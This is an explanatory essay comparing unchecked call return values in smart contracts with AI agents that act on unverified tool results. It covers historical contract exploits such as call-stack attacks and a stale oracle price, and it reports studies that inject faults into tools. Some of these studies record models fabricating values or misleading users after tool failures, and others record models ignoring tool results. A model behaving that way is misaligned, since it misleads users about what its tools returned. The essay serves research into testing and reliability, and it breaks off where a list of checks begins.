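# Unchecked return values in smart contracts as a model for AI agents that act on unverified tool results

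## How contract calls and agent tool calls report failure

An unchecked return value is a fault in which a program calls other code and continues without checking the reply that shows whether the call succeeded. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists it as number 252. In many programs, the fault causes a crash or a wrong figure that somebody later corrects. In a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out digital currency on a blockchain, it can permanently record a payment as made when the money never arrived. The SWC Registry, a catalogue of contract weaknesses, files the contract version under the same number in its entry *Unchecked Call Return Value*. In that version, the calling contract keeps running after the contract it called has failed.

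AI agents built on language models can fail in a similar way. An agent acts by calling tools, for example to search a database, run a program or issue a refund, and each result is added to the text the model reads next. If the refund failed or the database returned last month's figures, and the model continues as if the refund had gone through or the figures were current, the agent has acted on an unverified result.

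Smart contracts are a useful model for agents because their record is long and unusually public. Their code sits on an open ledger, where researchers can examine thousands of contracts at once. Research on how agents handle tool results is much newer. No published paper appears to develop the comparison, so it has to draw on two separate literatures. Similarities between the two are a reason to look for the same faults in agents, but not evidence that agents have them.

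### Contracts, transactions and gas

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, each checking what the others add. Most of the contract record concerns Ethereum, a blockchain that stores programs as well as balances. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, defines a smart contract as code and data at a particular address. The contract is an account with its own balance, but no user controls it, and it runs as programmed. The page compares it to a vending machine, which takes money and a selection and dispenses a snack. The page's sample contract sells cupcakes for one ether each (ether is Ethereum's currency) and refuses the sale if the payment is too low or the cupcakes have run out.

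Mistakes in smart contracts are hard to fix. Users cannot reverse their transactions with a contract, and *Making Smart Contracts Smarter* (Luu, Chu and colleagues, 2016) points out that nobody can patch a faulty contract without reversing the blockchain. Later designs let owners replace the code behind a fixed address, but only if they planned for it in advance.

A contract does nothing until someone sends a transaction, which *Transactions*, from the same documentation, defines as a signed instruction from an account. The transaction names a recipient and an amount of ether, and may include input data specifying which of the contract's functions to run and with what arguments. Contracts cannot send transactions themselves, but a running contract can send a request, known as an external call, to another contract or account. The external call is part of the original transaction, so one signed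 transaction can lead to calls through a chain of contracts written by unrelated programmers.

Each step of the computation uses gas, which the sender pays for in ether. The sender sets a limit in advance, which stops a faulty or hostile program from looping forever. *Gas and fees* gives the example of a plain payment, which uses 21,000 units of gas, so a sender who allowed 50,000 gets 29,000 back. If a contract runs out of gas before it finishes, the network undoes the contract's changes, but the sender still pays for all the gas. A contract passes some of its gas along with each external call, often without any way to work out how much the other contract will need, so the call can fail by running out of gas.

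### Two ways a failed call comes back

An external call can also fail because the called contract hits an error, such as a division by zero, or because a condition its programmer set does not hold. Whatever the cause, the called contract reverts, which means it stops with an error and undoes the state changes it has made in that call. What happens to the caller depends on how its programmer wrote the call.

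Most calls in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, look like ordinary function calls. When one of these fails, the caller reverts, undoing its changes, and the error passes up to the next caller, and so on to the top of the chain. For example, suppose a shop contract marks an item as sold and then calls a second contract to collect the money. If the collection fails, the shop contract reverts too and the item is no longer marked as sold, even though the shop's programmer wrote no code to handle the failure. *Expressions and Control Structures*, part of Solidity's official documentation, explains that once an expected effect has failed to occur, "there is no safe way to continue execution".

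The four main low-level calls are `send`, which transfers ether; `call`, which can also pass any data; `delegatecall`, which runs another contract's code on the caller's own stored data; and `staticcall`, which can only read. When one of these calls fails, the called contract still reverts, but the caller receives the value false and moves on to its next line. Unless the programmer writes code to check that value, the caller continues as if the call had succeeded.

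```solidity
target.call(data);                  // the flag is lost

(bool ok, ) = target.call(data);    // the flag is kept,
require(ok);                        // and a false one stops the caller
```

The `require` line makes the caller revert if the flag is false, which restores the behaviour of an ordinary call. Foundry, a toolkit for Solidity programmers, includes a linter (a program that scans source code for likely faults) that rates the first pattern "High" severity. The rule, *Unchecked low-level call*, also catches a less obvious version, in which the programmer keeps the returned data but discards the flag. In both versions, the code after the call treats a failed call the same as a successful one.

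Luu and colleagues traced the consequences in a real contract, a game called King of the Ether Throne. When a player paid the current price to become king, the contract sent compensation to the outgoing king with `send`, then recorded the new player as king. On one occasion the outgoing king's address belonged to a contract instead of an ordinary account. Receiving the money meant running that contract's code, which needed more gas than `send` had supplied, so the call failed. The compensation went back to the game and `send` returned false, but the game didn't check the result and crowned the new player anyway. The old king lost the throne and received nothing. No attacker was involved, and the incident ended the game.

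An attacker could have produced the same result on purpose. Ethereum limits a chain of nested calls to 1,024, and at the time a hostile contract could call itself 1,023 times before claiming the throne, which guaranteed that the payment to the old king would fail. Changes to the gas rules have since prevented this attack. According to Solidity's current documentation, a caller always keeps at least 1/64 of its gas, so at most (63/64)^1023 of the original amount, about one ten-millionth, is left at the bottom of such a chain. A transaction that began with sixty million units would have about six left, too few to make a call. The new rules did not fix the separate fault of leaving the flag unchecked, and calls can still fail for other reasons.

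Programmers still use low-level calls partly because a caller sometimes needs to keep running after a call fails. A contract that pays a hundred investors at once should not fail because one investor's receiving contract is broken. Solidity also offers `try`/`catch` for ordinary calls, which makes the failure handling more visible. The called contract's changes are undone, and the caller continues in a block of code written for failures. The sample contract in Solidity's documentation requests a value from a data feed. When the feed fails, the contract adds one to an error count and returns the pair (0, false), and after ten failures it refuses all further requests. If the programmer of the contract that receives this pair uses the zero without checking the false, that contract will treat a failed lookup as a rate of zero.

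### When the flag itself misleads

Checking the flag is not always enough, because a call that did nothing can still return true. The Ethereum Virtual Machine, which defines how every computer on the network runs contract code, treats a call to an address with no code as a success. This makes sense for plain payments, because an ordinary user's account normally has no code. But a contract also receives true when it makes a low-level call to run a function at a mistyped address that has no code.

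For ordinary calls, the Solidity compiler adds a check that the address holds code. Since version 0.8.10, it omits this check when the caller expects data back, because an empty address returns none, and trying to decode the missing data causes a revert anyway. Low-level calls have neither protection, so the programmer has to test whether the account exists before making the call.

A token is a contract that keeps balances in its own currency. Under the usual standard, its transfer function returns true when a transfer succeeds, but some widely used tokens return nothing. A caller that makes an ordinary call and is written to read a true-or-false value reverts when none is returned, undoing a transfer that had worked. If the caller makes a low-level call instead, it receives a flag of true and an empty reply, the same result it would get from an address with no code. Only a separate check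 that a contract exists at the address distinguishes the two cases.

When a token's transfer function returns a boolean, the caller gets two values to check. The call's success flag shows that the function finished, and the returned boolean shows whether the token made the transfer. The boolean can be false while the flag is true, so code that checks only the flag can record a payment that never happened.

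### The argument from atomicity

Luu and colleagues treated the flag as a flaw in Ethereum's design as well as in programmers' habits. Their argument starts from atomicity, the property that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. Let σ be the state of the blockchain, meaning the balance, code and stored data of every account. A transaction that runs to its end moves the blockchain from σ to a new state σ″, while one that ends in an exception leaves it at σ, whatever the code had done before the exception, so the transaction as a whole is atomic apart from fees.

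Calls between contracts work differently. In Luu and colleagues' formal model, a successful call places a 1 on the caller's stack, the working list of values that its next instructions read. An exception in the called contract places a 0 there instead, and the caller proceeds to its next instruction. The same 0 appears when the caller has too little ether for the payment or when the chain of calls has already reached its maximum depth, so the 0 does not identify the cause. The transaction can then finish normally with only some of its intended effects recorded on the blockchain. In the throne game, the transaction was meant to pay the old king and crown the new one, but the blockchain recorded only the coronation. Luu and colleagues concluded that Ethereum transactions are not atomic. They thought this serious because most transfers of money on Ethereum use the call instruction.

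A defender of the design could argue that the called contract's part is still all or nothing, and that a caller continues after a failure because its programmer chose that. This argument fits `try`/`catch` well enough but fits the throne game badly, since there is no sign that anyone chose to crown a new king after a failed payment, and the game continued by default.

Luu and colleagues' model also shows how small the technical difference is between ordinary and low-level calls. Both use the same machine instruction, which returns 0 for failure or 1 for success. For ordinary calls, the compiler adds a few instructions that check for the 0 and raise a new exception, but programmers have to add these themselves for low-level calls. The two conventions therefore differ mainly in their default, which determines what happens when a programmer forgets the check.

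### How a tool result reaches a model

Defaults matter for agents too, though more parts lie between the failure and the decision about what to do next. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent adds a set of tools and a harness, the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls and hands back the results. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps:

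1. The application sends the model a request together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model writes a final answer or makes further tool calls.

When a user asks about the weather in Paris, for instance, the model writes a call to a tool named `get_weather` with Paris as the argument. The harness runs the lookup and adds the tool result, 25 degrees, to the text the model uses to write its answer. The model has no contact with the weather service and receives only the tool result. In this interface, the result is typically a string in whatever format the developer prefers, such as structured data, an error code or plain prose, and the model interprets it as best it can.

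The comparison with contracts becomes weaker here. A return flag in Solidity has one fixed meaning, and a `require` line treats it the same way on every run. An agent's model reads a phrase such as "request timed out" among thousands of other words, and the phrase's effect on its next step can vary with the model, the wording and chance. A reviewer can find an unchecked call by reading a contract's source code. No line of code shows how a model will respond to an error message, so the reviewer has to run the agent and watch what it does.

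News of a failure can also get lost in two places. Suppose a search tool cannot reach its database. The tool's code may catch the error and return an empty list, in which case even a very careful model sees a successful search with no hits. Or the error may reach the model intact and the model may carry on regardless. Two terms help to keep these apart. A loud failure is a failed call that comes back with an explicit error. A silent failure is a call that reports success and returns something well-formed but wrong, partial or stale. The empty list is a loud failure that the tool's own code has turned into a silent one. (A low-level contract call that returns false counts as loud in this usage, although contract programmers often describe it as failing silently.)

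### How protocols and frameworks mark errors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent's software (the client) call tools provided by other programs (servers). The specification's section on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of failure. Protocol errors are problems with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, or faults in the server. The client receives an error message instead of a result. Tool execution errors occur when a tool receives a proper request but cannot carry it out, perhaps because a service is down or a date is out of range. The client then receives an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and text that explains the problem. In the specification's example, a tool rejects a departure date, and the text states that the date must be in the future and gives the current date, so a model can correct its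 mistake.

The specification separates requirements from recommendations, and most of the requirements apply to servers. A server may publish an output schema, a formal description of the structure of its results, and must then return results that match it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients check results against the schema, validate results in general before passing them to the model, and pass on tool execution errors. A schema check would catch a weather report with no temperature but not one with the wrong temperature.

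According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, when a tool's code throws an exception, MCP's official toolkit for the TypeScript programming language catches it by default and returns a result with `isError` set to true and the exception's message as the text. The only exception it doesn't handle this way is one used when the user has to visit a web page first. In the messaging format, the reply is a successful result that contains a failure, much like the token call whose flag is true and whose returned value is false.

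The toolkit's documentation illustrates the benefit with a tool that reads notes. If the model requests a note named "drafts", the tool returns text saying that no such note exists and that the only known one is "welcome", so the model can retry with that name. The documentation advises developers to put the hint in the text because the model has nothing else to work with. In the same example, the code for a successful read returns its text without setting the flag. A developer who catches an exception by hand and returns an apology without setting the flag has therefore reported a success.

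The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have moved further towards reporting errors as text over time. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a finalised change to the standard, reclassified invalid arguments so that models could read the error message and correct themselves without human help. The stated reason was a higher task completion rate.

In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, a component called *ToolNode* runs the tools. By default, it turns an error into text for the model only if the model caused the error by supplying invalid arguments. It re-raises errors that occur inside the tool, so they pass to the developer's code and stop the run if nothing there catches them. Developers can change this with a single setting, where `True` converts every exception into text and `False` converts none. They can also list the exception types to catch,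 or supply a fixed message, from which the model learns only that something failed.

If a database outage occurs during a tool call, the model therefore receives the error and can respond to it under the default in MCP's toolkit, but not under the default in LangGraph's component. Other systems also differ. Genkit's *Agent error handling* explains that in the Go version of this Google framework, a failing tool makes its whole turn report an internal error, whatever status the tool returned. AWS's *Reporting an error* has developers using Amazon's Nova models send back a tool result with its status set to "error" and the exception's message inside. OpenAI's *Functions* describes a `success` field in the Agents API, which is true when the tool returns an output and false when it returns an error message that the agent can use.

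The OpenAI page also notes that if the connection drops before a function's result is saved, the function may already have run and changed something in the world. The caller can't tell whether it did, so the page advises checking the outcome before running the function again. Contracts do not have this problem within a transaction, because an external call has either completed or reverted by the time the caller's next line runs.

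### Matching the two settings

The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| | Smart contract | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The contract that makes the external call | The model, which writes the tool call, and the harness, which runs it |
| Callee | Another contract or account | A program, service or other tool outside the model |
| Flag | True or false from a low-level call | A field such as `isError`, `status` or `success`, or only words in the text |
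| Stored state | Balances and records on the blockchain, which a revert restores | Files, databases and sent messages, with no general way to restore them |
| Adversary | Anyone who can send a transaction or deploy a contract | Anyone who controls a tool or can place text in its results |

The comparison between contract calls and agent tool calls is weakest for stored state. Turning an exception into text in an agent's run has roughly the same effect as turning one into a 0 in a transaction, because the caller continues by default in both cases. But Luu and colleagues were objecting to the loss of a guarantee that failure undoes earlier changes, and an agent's run never had that guarantee. If an agent developer copies the ordinary Solidity call, the run stops when a tool fails, but its earlier actions are not undone. For example, when LangGraph stops a run because a tool failed, an email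 the agent sent two steps earlier stays sent.

Contracts usually face adversaries more often than agents do, though an agent's exposure depends on its tools. Anyone can join Ethereum, contracts hold money, and Solidity's documentation warns that a called contract can do almost anything, including call back into its caller before the first call has finished. Luu and colleagues contrasted Ethereum with closed systems such as cloud services, where the threat is accidental failure. An agent that uses only its owner's internal tools resembles a closed system, while one that reads web pages or connects to strangers' servers is closer to a contract. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server.

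With those differences in mind, the contract record suggests five expectations about agents:

1. Ignored failures stay common despite warnings.
2. A success flag does not vouch for the value that comes with it.
3. An enforced stop works better than a warning.
4. Calling out before updating one's own records is dangerous.
5. Few unchecked calls lead to loss.

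## Checking whether the call succeeded

The simplest thing to learn about a caller is how it responds to a call that is clearly marked as failed. Reading a contract's code shows whether it checks for failure, and researchers have counted how many contracts lack the check. Testing an agent requires making its tools fail and observing what it does next. Both kinds of evidence help test the first expectation, that ignored failures stay common despite warnings.

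### How the throne game lost a payment

The failure of King of the Ether Throne, which OpenZeppelin, a contract security company, lists under February 2016, came down to two steps. In simplified form:

```solidity
king.send(compensation);   // returns false if the payment fails
king = newPlayer;          // runs either way
```

*King of the Ether Hack* (Major Tom, 2018) explains that the game sent only 2,300 units of gas with the payment, too little for a wallet contract made with Mist, an early Ethereum wallet program, to accept it. `send` returned `false`, but the first line didn't check the result, so the second line still ran and crowned the new player.

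The game worked correctly for every king with an ordinary account, so its programmer could have tested it many times without seeing the fault. The Hacking Distributed blog post *Scanning Live Ethereum Contracts for the "Unchecked-Send" Bug* puts the missing payment at 200 ether, worth more than $2,000 when the post appeared. The old king's money was stuck in the contract until the developer released it through an unrelated function, which a dishonest owner could have used to steal it.

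Wrapping the first line in `require` would have made the failed call revert the whole transaction, so the old king would have kept the throne. However, a king whose wallet always made the call fail could then never be replaced.

### Warnings and missing checks

The firm Least Authority had already warned publicly about the danger in a security report that the Ethereum Foundation commissioned in March 2015. The firm also asked for many more examples of defensive code in Ethereum's documentation. It compared the existing examples to introductory C++ textbooks, which often leave out error checks to keep the code readable and so teach readers to leave them out too. The only official response that Hacking Distributed knew of was a short warning in Solidity's documentation to always check the return value of `send`.

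The warning did not prevent further cases. EtherPot, a popular lottery, had the same fault almost a year before the throne game failed. An early version of the BTCRelay contract had it too. Its programmers applied the wrong fix at first, even though a security audit had pointed out the problem.

To see how many programmers followed the advice, Hacking Distributed scanned the contracts in a public repository of Solidity source code and on the blockchain itself, both as they stood on 20 March 2016. The scan looked for rough signs of two defences. The first sign was any use of `send`'s return value. The second was any external call besides `send`, because a careful programmer could make a test call to check that calls were still possible before paying.

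| | Source programs | Contracts on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 361 | 13,645 |
| Used `send` | 56 | 1,618 |
| No sign of either defence | 36 | 1,498 |
| Might check the return value | 11 | 30 |
| Might make a test call | 9 | 90 |

Hacking Distributed then checked the source code of the 36 undefended programs by hand and confirmed that in 32 of them, the contract's records could change even if the payment failed. In the other four, a failed payment did no harm. The scan also wrongly treated some programs as defended, since none of those that seemed to make a test call actually made one. WeiFund, a crowdfunding program, passed because its refund function sometimes made another external call for an unrelated reason.

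About 64% of the source programs that used `send` showed no defence, compared with about 93% of the contracts on the blockchain. The 93% figure comes from the rough scan alone, since most deployed contracts come without readable source code. Copies may account for part of the gap, because people often deploy the same program many times and each copy counts as a contract.

Copying certainly affected the larger count by Luu and colleagues, who examined 19,366 contracts as of 5 May 2016. Their tool, Oyente, uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs to follow each possible path through the code. After every external call, Oyente checked for the instruction that tests whether the top value on the stack is 0. It flagged 5,411 contracts (27.9%) that lacked this test, but only 1,385 of these were distinct programs. Luu and colleagues found source code for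 116 of the distinct programs and confirmed by reading it that all of them lacked the check.

The 27.9% and the 93% are compatible because they have different denominators. Luu and colleagues divided by all contracts, including those that make no external calls. On that basis, Hacking Distributed's 1,498 contracts are about 11% of the blockchain contracts in its scan. Oyente also checked external calls other than `send`, which would raise its count. Both studies measured missing checks, not how many contracts lost money.

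Luu and colleagues also suggested why programmers left out the check. None of the 180,394 calls between contracts they examined went deeper than 50 nested calls, far below the limit of 1,024. A programmer watching normal use would therefore never see a call fail because the chain was too deep. This explanation covers only one kind of failure. The wallet in the throne game ran out of gas, which could happen at any depth.

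### Forcing a payment to fail

A hostile contract could exploit the depth limit by calling itself until the call stack, the list of unfinished calls, was almost full, and then calling its victim. The victim's code would run, but every payment it attempted would fail. This happened whether the recipient was a wallet contract or an ordinary account, so recipients could do nothing to protect themselves.

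An attacker could profit from a missing check by deliberately making a call fail. EtherID, one of the most active contracts on Ethereum at the time, let people buy and sell names. When somebody bought a name, the contract paid the current owner with `send` and then transferred the name without checking that the payment had arrived. A buyer who filled the call stack first could make the payment fail and still get the name, leaving the seller with nothing. Luu and colleagues confirmed that a call-stack attack worked by carrying one out on Ethereum's main network, using only their own accounts.

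A contract's owners could also exploit a missing check. PonziGovernMental was an openly advertised pyramid scheme in which new investments paid earlier investors and added to a jackpot. It held 1,099.5 ether, more than any other contract that Oyente flagged for a missing check. Its owners could have called it with the call stack almost full, so that all its payments to investors failed and the ether stayed in the contract. The contract would have continued as if the payments had succeeded, and a second, ordinary call would have sent its whole balance to the owners.

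Checking the return value would have stopped these attacks. Hacking Distributed recommended the test call instead, because it let a contract with several people to pay stop when the call stack was full but continue when one recipient's wallet was broken. Neither remedy protected contracts already on the blockchain. The attacks ended in October 2016, when Ethereum adopted EIP-150, which introduced the 63/64 limit on how much gas a caller can pass on. This protected both old and new contracts without requiring changes to their code.

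### Making an agent's tools fail

A contract with an unchecked `send` ignores every failure of that call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) used fault injection (deliberately making a system's calls fail or return something wrong) to find out how often agents do the same. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Its tools act on working simulations, including a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service, so a tester can compare the state an agent leaves behind with the state it should have left.

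Each trial contained either no fault or one of four:

- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the agent gets a message that the tool is unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the call returns an error about an unknown argument.
- **Corrupted value:** the call succeeds, but the content is wrong. A number may be off by 20 to 60 percent, for instance, or a list may lack an item.

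The first three are loud failures and the last is a silent one. Kraishan ran six models in three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and a model from the same family that does not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted each task twice under each of the five conditions, for 240 trials per model. Another 480 trials tested a change to the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. In 226 of these the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so Kraishan analysed the other 1,694.

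A separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the tool result as a problem. It read the call, the result and what the agent said next, but had no information about whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan also coded a sample of 92 trials by hand, and these labels matched the model's in 85.9% of them.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
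|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Across the three loud failures, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. The rates were almost identical for all three, even though one failure calls for trying again, another for finding a different tool and the third for rewriting the call. The agents seem to have reacted to the error message itself. The simulations also produced some errors of their own, such as a refused login, and agents acknowledged 90% of those in trials where Kraishan had injected no failure.

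Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials (first row) even though the call had worked, so the other figures look somewhat better than they are. If agents would have reported a problem in the same share of the other trials regardless of the fault, then the faults themselves prompted a report in about 88% of loud cases and 44% of silent ones. Silent failures are harder to detect because nothing marks the value as wrong.

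Some of the 8.7% of loud failures counted as missed may not be oversights either. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that saw an error and quietly tried again could count as having missed it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured only what the model finally told the user. They asked the model for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a made-up bank account, and made the tool return nothing usable however often the model tried. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one.

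When the tool returned a server error or a timeout, their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest answers under a prompt like the ones companies use. Under a neutral prompt, the rate was 1.2%, or one answer in 86, for each error. Almost all the dishonest answers followed results marked "ok" that contained nothing usable. The task was easier than Kraishan's because the model had only one question to answer and did not have to keep track of a longer plan. But in both tests, a model that received an explicit error usually responded to it.

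### From noticing to recovering

In a contract, a `require` line both detects a failure and deals with it, because the revert undoes the transaction's earlier changes. An agent that notices a failure still has to work out what to do next. Kraishan measured this separately, by comparing the state of the simulation at the end of each trial with the state the same model reached on the same task without a fault. If S is the final state of a trial and R is the state after the fault-free run, their agreement is

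A(S, R) = (fields of R that have the same value in S) / (all fields of R).

The agent recovered only if A was 1, so a single field with a different value counted as a failure to recover.

This measure needs a baseline because models do not behave identically each time. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking and 41.7% for three of the other models. Compared with the 63.3% baseline, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. According to Kraishan, this is because trying again cannot bring back a lost tool. The small drops after the other faults could be chance, but ordinary runs vary so much that the test might have missed a modest effect.

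The high recovery rate after a corrupted value may include runs in which the agent missed the error. The simulation's own records stayed correct, so an agent that merely repeated a wrong figure to the user would still have finished in the right state.

Agents recovered about equally often whether they treated the result as a problem (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%). However, that comparison mixes easy and hard faults. Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the failure. When Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some models may simply be better at both noticing failures and recovering from them.

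Failures also led to extra tool calls. After a fault, agents called a single tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the kind of fault. They rarely repeated exactly the same call, so most of these calls were attempts with changed arguments. Kraishan stopped every trial after 15 tool calls. Agents reached that cap in 31.7% of the trials with a renamed parameter, but also in 23.2% of those with no fault.

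### Reasoning models and reminders to check

Thinking for longer may not make a model more careful about errors. In 450 matched pairs of trials, Kraishan found that reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

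The pattern was clearest for Qwen3, where the reasoning version detected 67.5% of faults and the non-reasoning version detected 84.0%. For Claude, the difference depended on how Kraishan analysed the data, and for DeepSeek it was not significant. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness did not run.

Kraishan suggests that the extra thinking may help a model more with finding another plan than with checking a value. Alternatively, a reasoning model might detect a problem in its private reasoning and change course without mentioning the problem in its reply. If the judge did not see that reasoning, it would record the model as noticing less and acting more, which is what Kraishan found. Either way, three pairs of models are too few to settle how reasoning models behave in general.

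Kraishan tested a more direct remedy by adding one line to the instructions for the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the standard version and 2.5 points for the reasoning version, both within the range of chance. Detection of loud failures was already too high to improve much, but detection of silent failures had plenty of room to improve and instead fell slightly, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

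Sethi and colleagues had more success with an instruction that made the model write a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. The instruction listed what counted as a failure, including errors, empty results and unreadable text. The share of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without requiring the status line, only reduced the share to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues concluded that the model needed a named alternative to answering.

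Their status line is close to a return flag. Its form is fixed, so a few lines of code in the harness can read it and hold back the answer, whereas Kraishan's reminder relied entirely on the model. Across several sets of trials, at least 99.69% of the answers marked FAILED reported the failure honestly. Sethi and colleagues also used a different model and much shorter tasks, so comparing the experiments can't show that the format alone made the difference.

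### Using a result that arrived intact

A caller can also mishandle a call that succeeds. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), Soni gave 19 models 1,000 questions on finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property, of which 750 required a tool and 250 did not. None of the tools failed. When a question required a tool, the tool returned a value different from the one the model was likely to remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result.

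Soni sorted the errors into four categories: skipping a needed call, ignoring a call's result, adding details that the tool had not returned, and calling a tool needlessly. A rule-based program and two language models voted on the category for each answer. The table gives the results for six of the models, in percent. The first four columns cover the 750 questions that needed a tool, and the last covers the 250 that did not.

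| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

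Ignoring the result is the closest match to a contract that discards what a call returns, and it was fairly rare. Every model except the two Llama models did it on fewer than 6% of the questions that needed a tool. Skipping the call was the more common error in 18 of the 19 models. Contracts have no equivalent error, because a contract makes every call on the path its code takes. Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid tool calls, but in several cases their answers still named a tool as the source of a plausible figure. The software that reads the model's output may be part of the reason one of the two made no valid calls.

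A model can score well on this test without checking its results, because Soni's tools returned surprising values that the model was supposed to accept. A model that accepted every tool result would do badly on Kraishan's test, which included corrupted values that the model was supposed to treat as suspect.

### Does the first expectation hold for agents?

Contract programmers often didn't check whether a call had succeeded, even though they had a published warning, but AI agents tend to notice errors that reach the model without being warned. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of these frameworks, smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave no dishonest answers after a server error or a timeout.

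The difference probably comes from what happens by default. A Solidity programmer has to write extra code to act on a return value of false. In an agent, the error message goes into the model's next input unless some code removes it, and if the model has just tried to look up a bank balance, a message saying that the lookup failed is obviously useful.

The record of unchecked return values in smart contracts may be a better guide to the ordinary code between the tool and the model. A programmer who catches a database error and returns an empty list discards a failure report, much as the throne game's code did. Tests that inject errors directly into the tool result do not measure how often programmers do this.

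Even for loud failures, an agent is less dependable than a contract with a `require` line, which catches every return value of `false`. If an agent misses 8.7% of explicit errors, as in Kraishan's trials, and the misses are independent, it has about a 60% chance of missing at least one error out of ten. At the 1.2% rate of dishonest answers that Sethi and colleagues measured under a neutral prompt, the chance of at least one dishonest answer out of ten is about 11%. Newer models have since overtaken those used in all three tests, so current agents may do better.

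## Checking the returned value when the call reports success

A success flag records only that a call completed, so it cannot reveal a silent failure. If a contract reads a currency's price from another contract, the call succeeds whether the stored price is ten seconds or ten days old. Kraishan's agents reacted to most error messages but missed many corrupted values. The caller has to test the returned value to catch such errors.

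### A price feed that stopped

Contracts cannot look anything up outside the blockchain, so a lending contract gets market prices from an oracle, a service that copies outside data onto the blockchain. Chainlink, an oracle network, publishes price feeds that combine many sources. A feed stores a new price when the market moves by more than a set threshold, or when a fixed period called the heartbeat passes. Between updates, every contract that reads the feed gets the stored price.

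This arrangement failed in May 2022, during the collapse of LUNA, the currency of the Terra blockchain. Venus Protocol, a lending service, accepted LUNA as collateral. According to a timeline Venus later published, Chainlink's LUNA feed hit its price floor at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, and Chainlink suspended it at $0.107. Venus's contracts kept lending at that price while the market price continued to fall. The Venus team noticed the difference four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01 and suspicious accounts were depositing large amounts of it. They paused the service at about 15:15, nearly six hours after the feed had stopped.

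People rushed to deposit a collapsing currency because they could borrow more against it than they paid for it. Let F be the price in the feed, m the market price, and c the share of a deposit's recorded value that the contract will lend. Someone who buys a token for m, deposits it, borrows cF and never repays the loan makes a profit of cF − m per token. With F at $0.107 and c at one half, the trade is profitable when the market price is below $0.0535. At a market price of $0.01, a dollar buys 100 tokens, which the contract values at $10.70 and accepts as collateral for a $5.35 loan.

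Venus put its shortfall at about $14.2 million, higher than early reports had. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) gave $11 million, and Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* gave $13.5 million. The second report also says that Blizz Finance, a lender on another blockchain, lost everything it held, about $8.3 million, and had no reserve to cover the loss.

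### Manipulated prices

A price can also be wrong because somebody has moved it. Many exchanges that run as contracts hold a pool of two currencies and set the price by a formula that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. In a pool with 10,000 tokens and $10,000, a token costs $1. A buyer who adds $10,000 doubles the dollars, so they receive half the tokens. The pool now holds $20,000 and 5,000 tokens, and its price is $4. A lending contract that reads its price from this pool will value every token at $4, including any the buyer already owned. In a pool a hundred times larger, the same purchase would move the price by about 2%.

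For this reason, Chainlink's *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* advises programmers to make sure that an asset trades in healthy volumes before they rely on its price, and to take extra care with feeds that depend on one exchange or one data provider. On its blog, Chainlink puts the losses from insecure price oracles at hundreds of millions of dollars, though it sells the alternative. (A price can also be wrong for a moment because the contract that supplies it is halfway through updating its records, which is a problem of ordering.)

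### Age, range and a second source

The published advice comes down to three checks:

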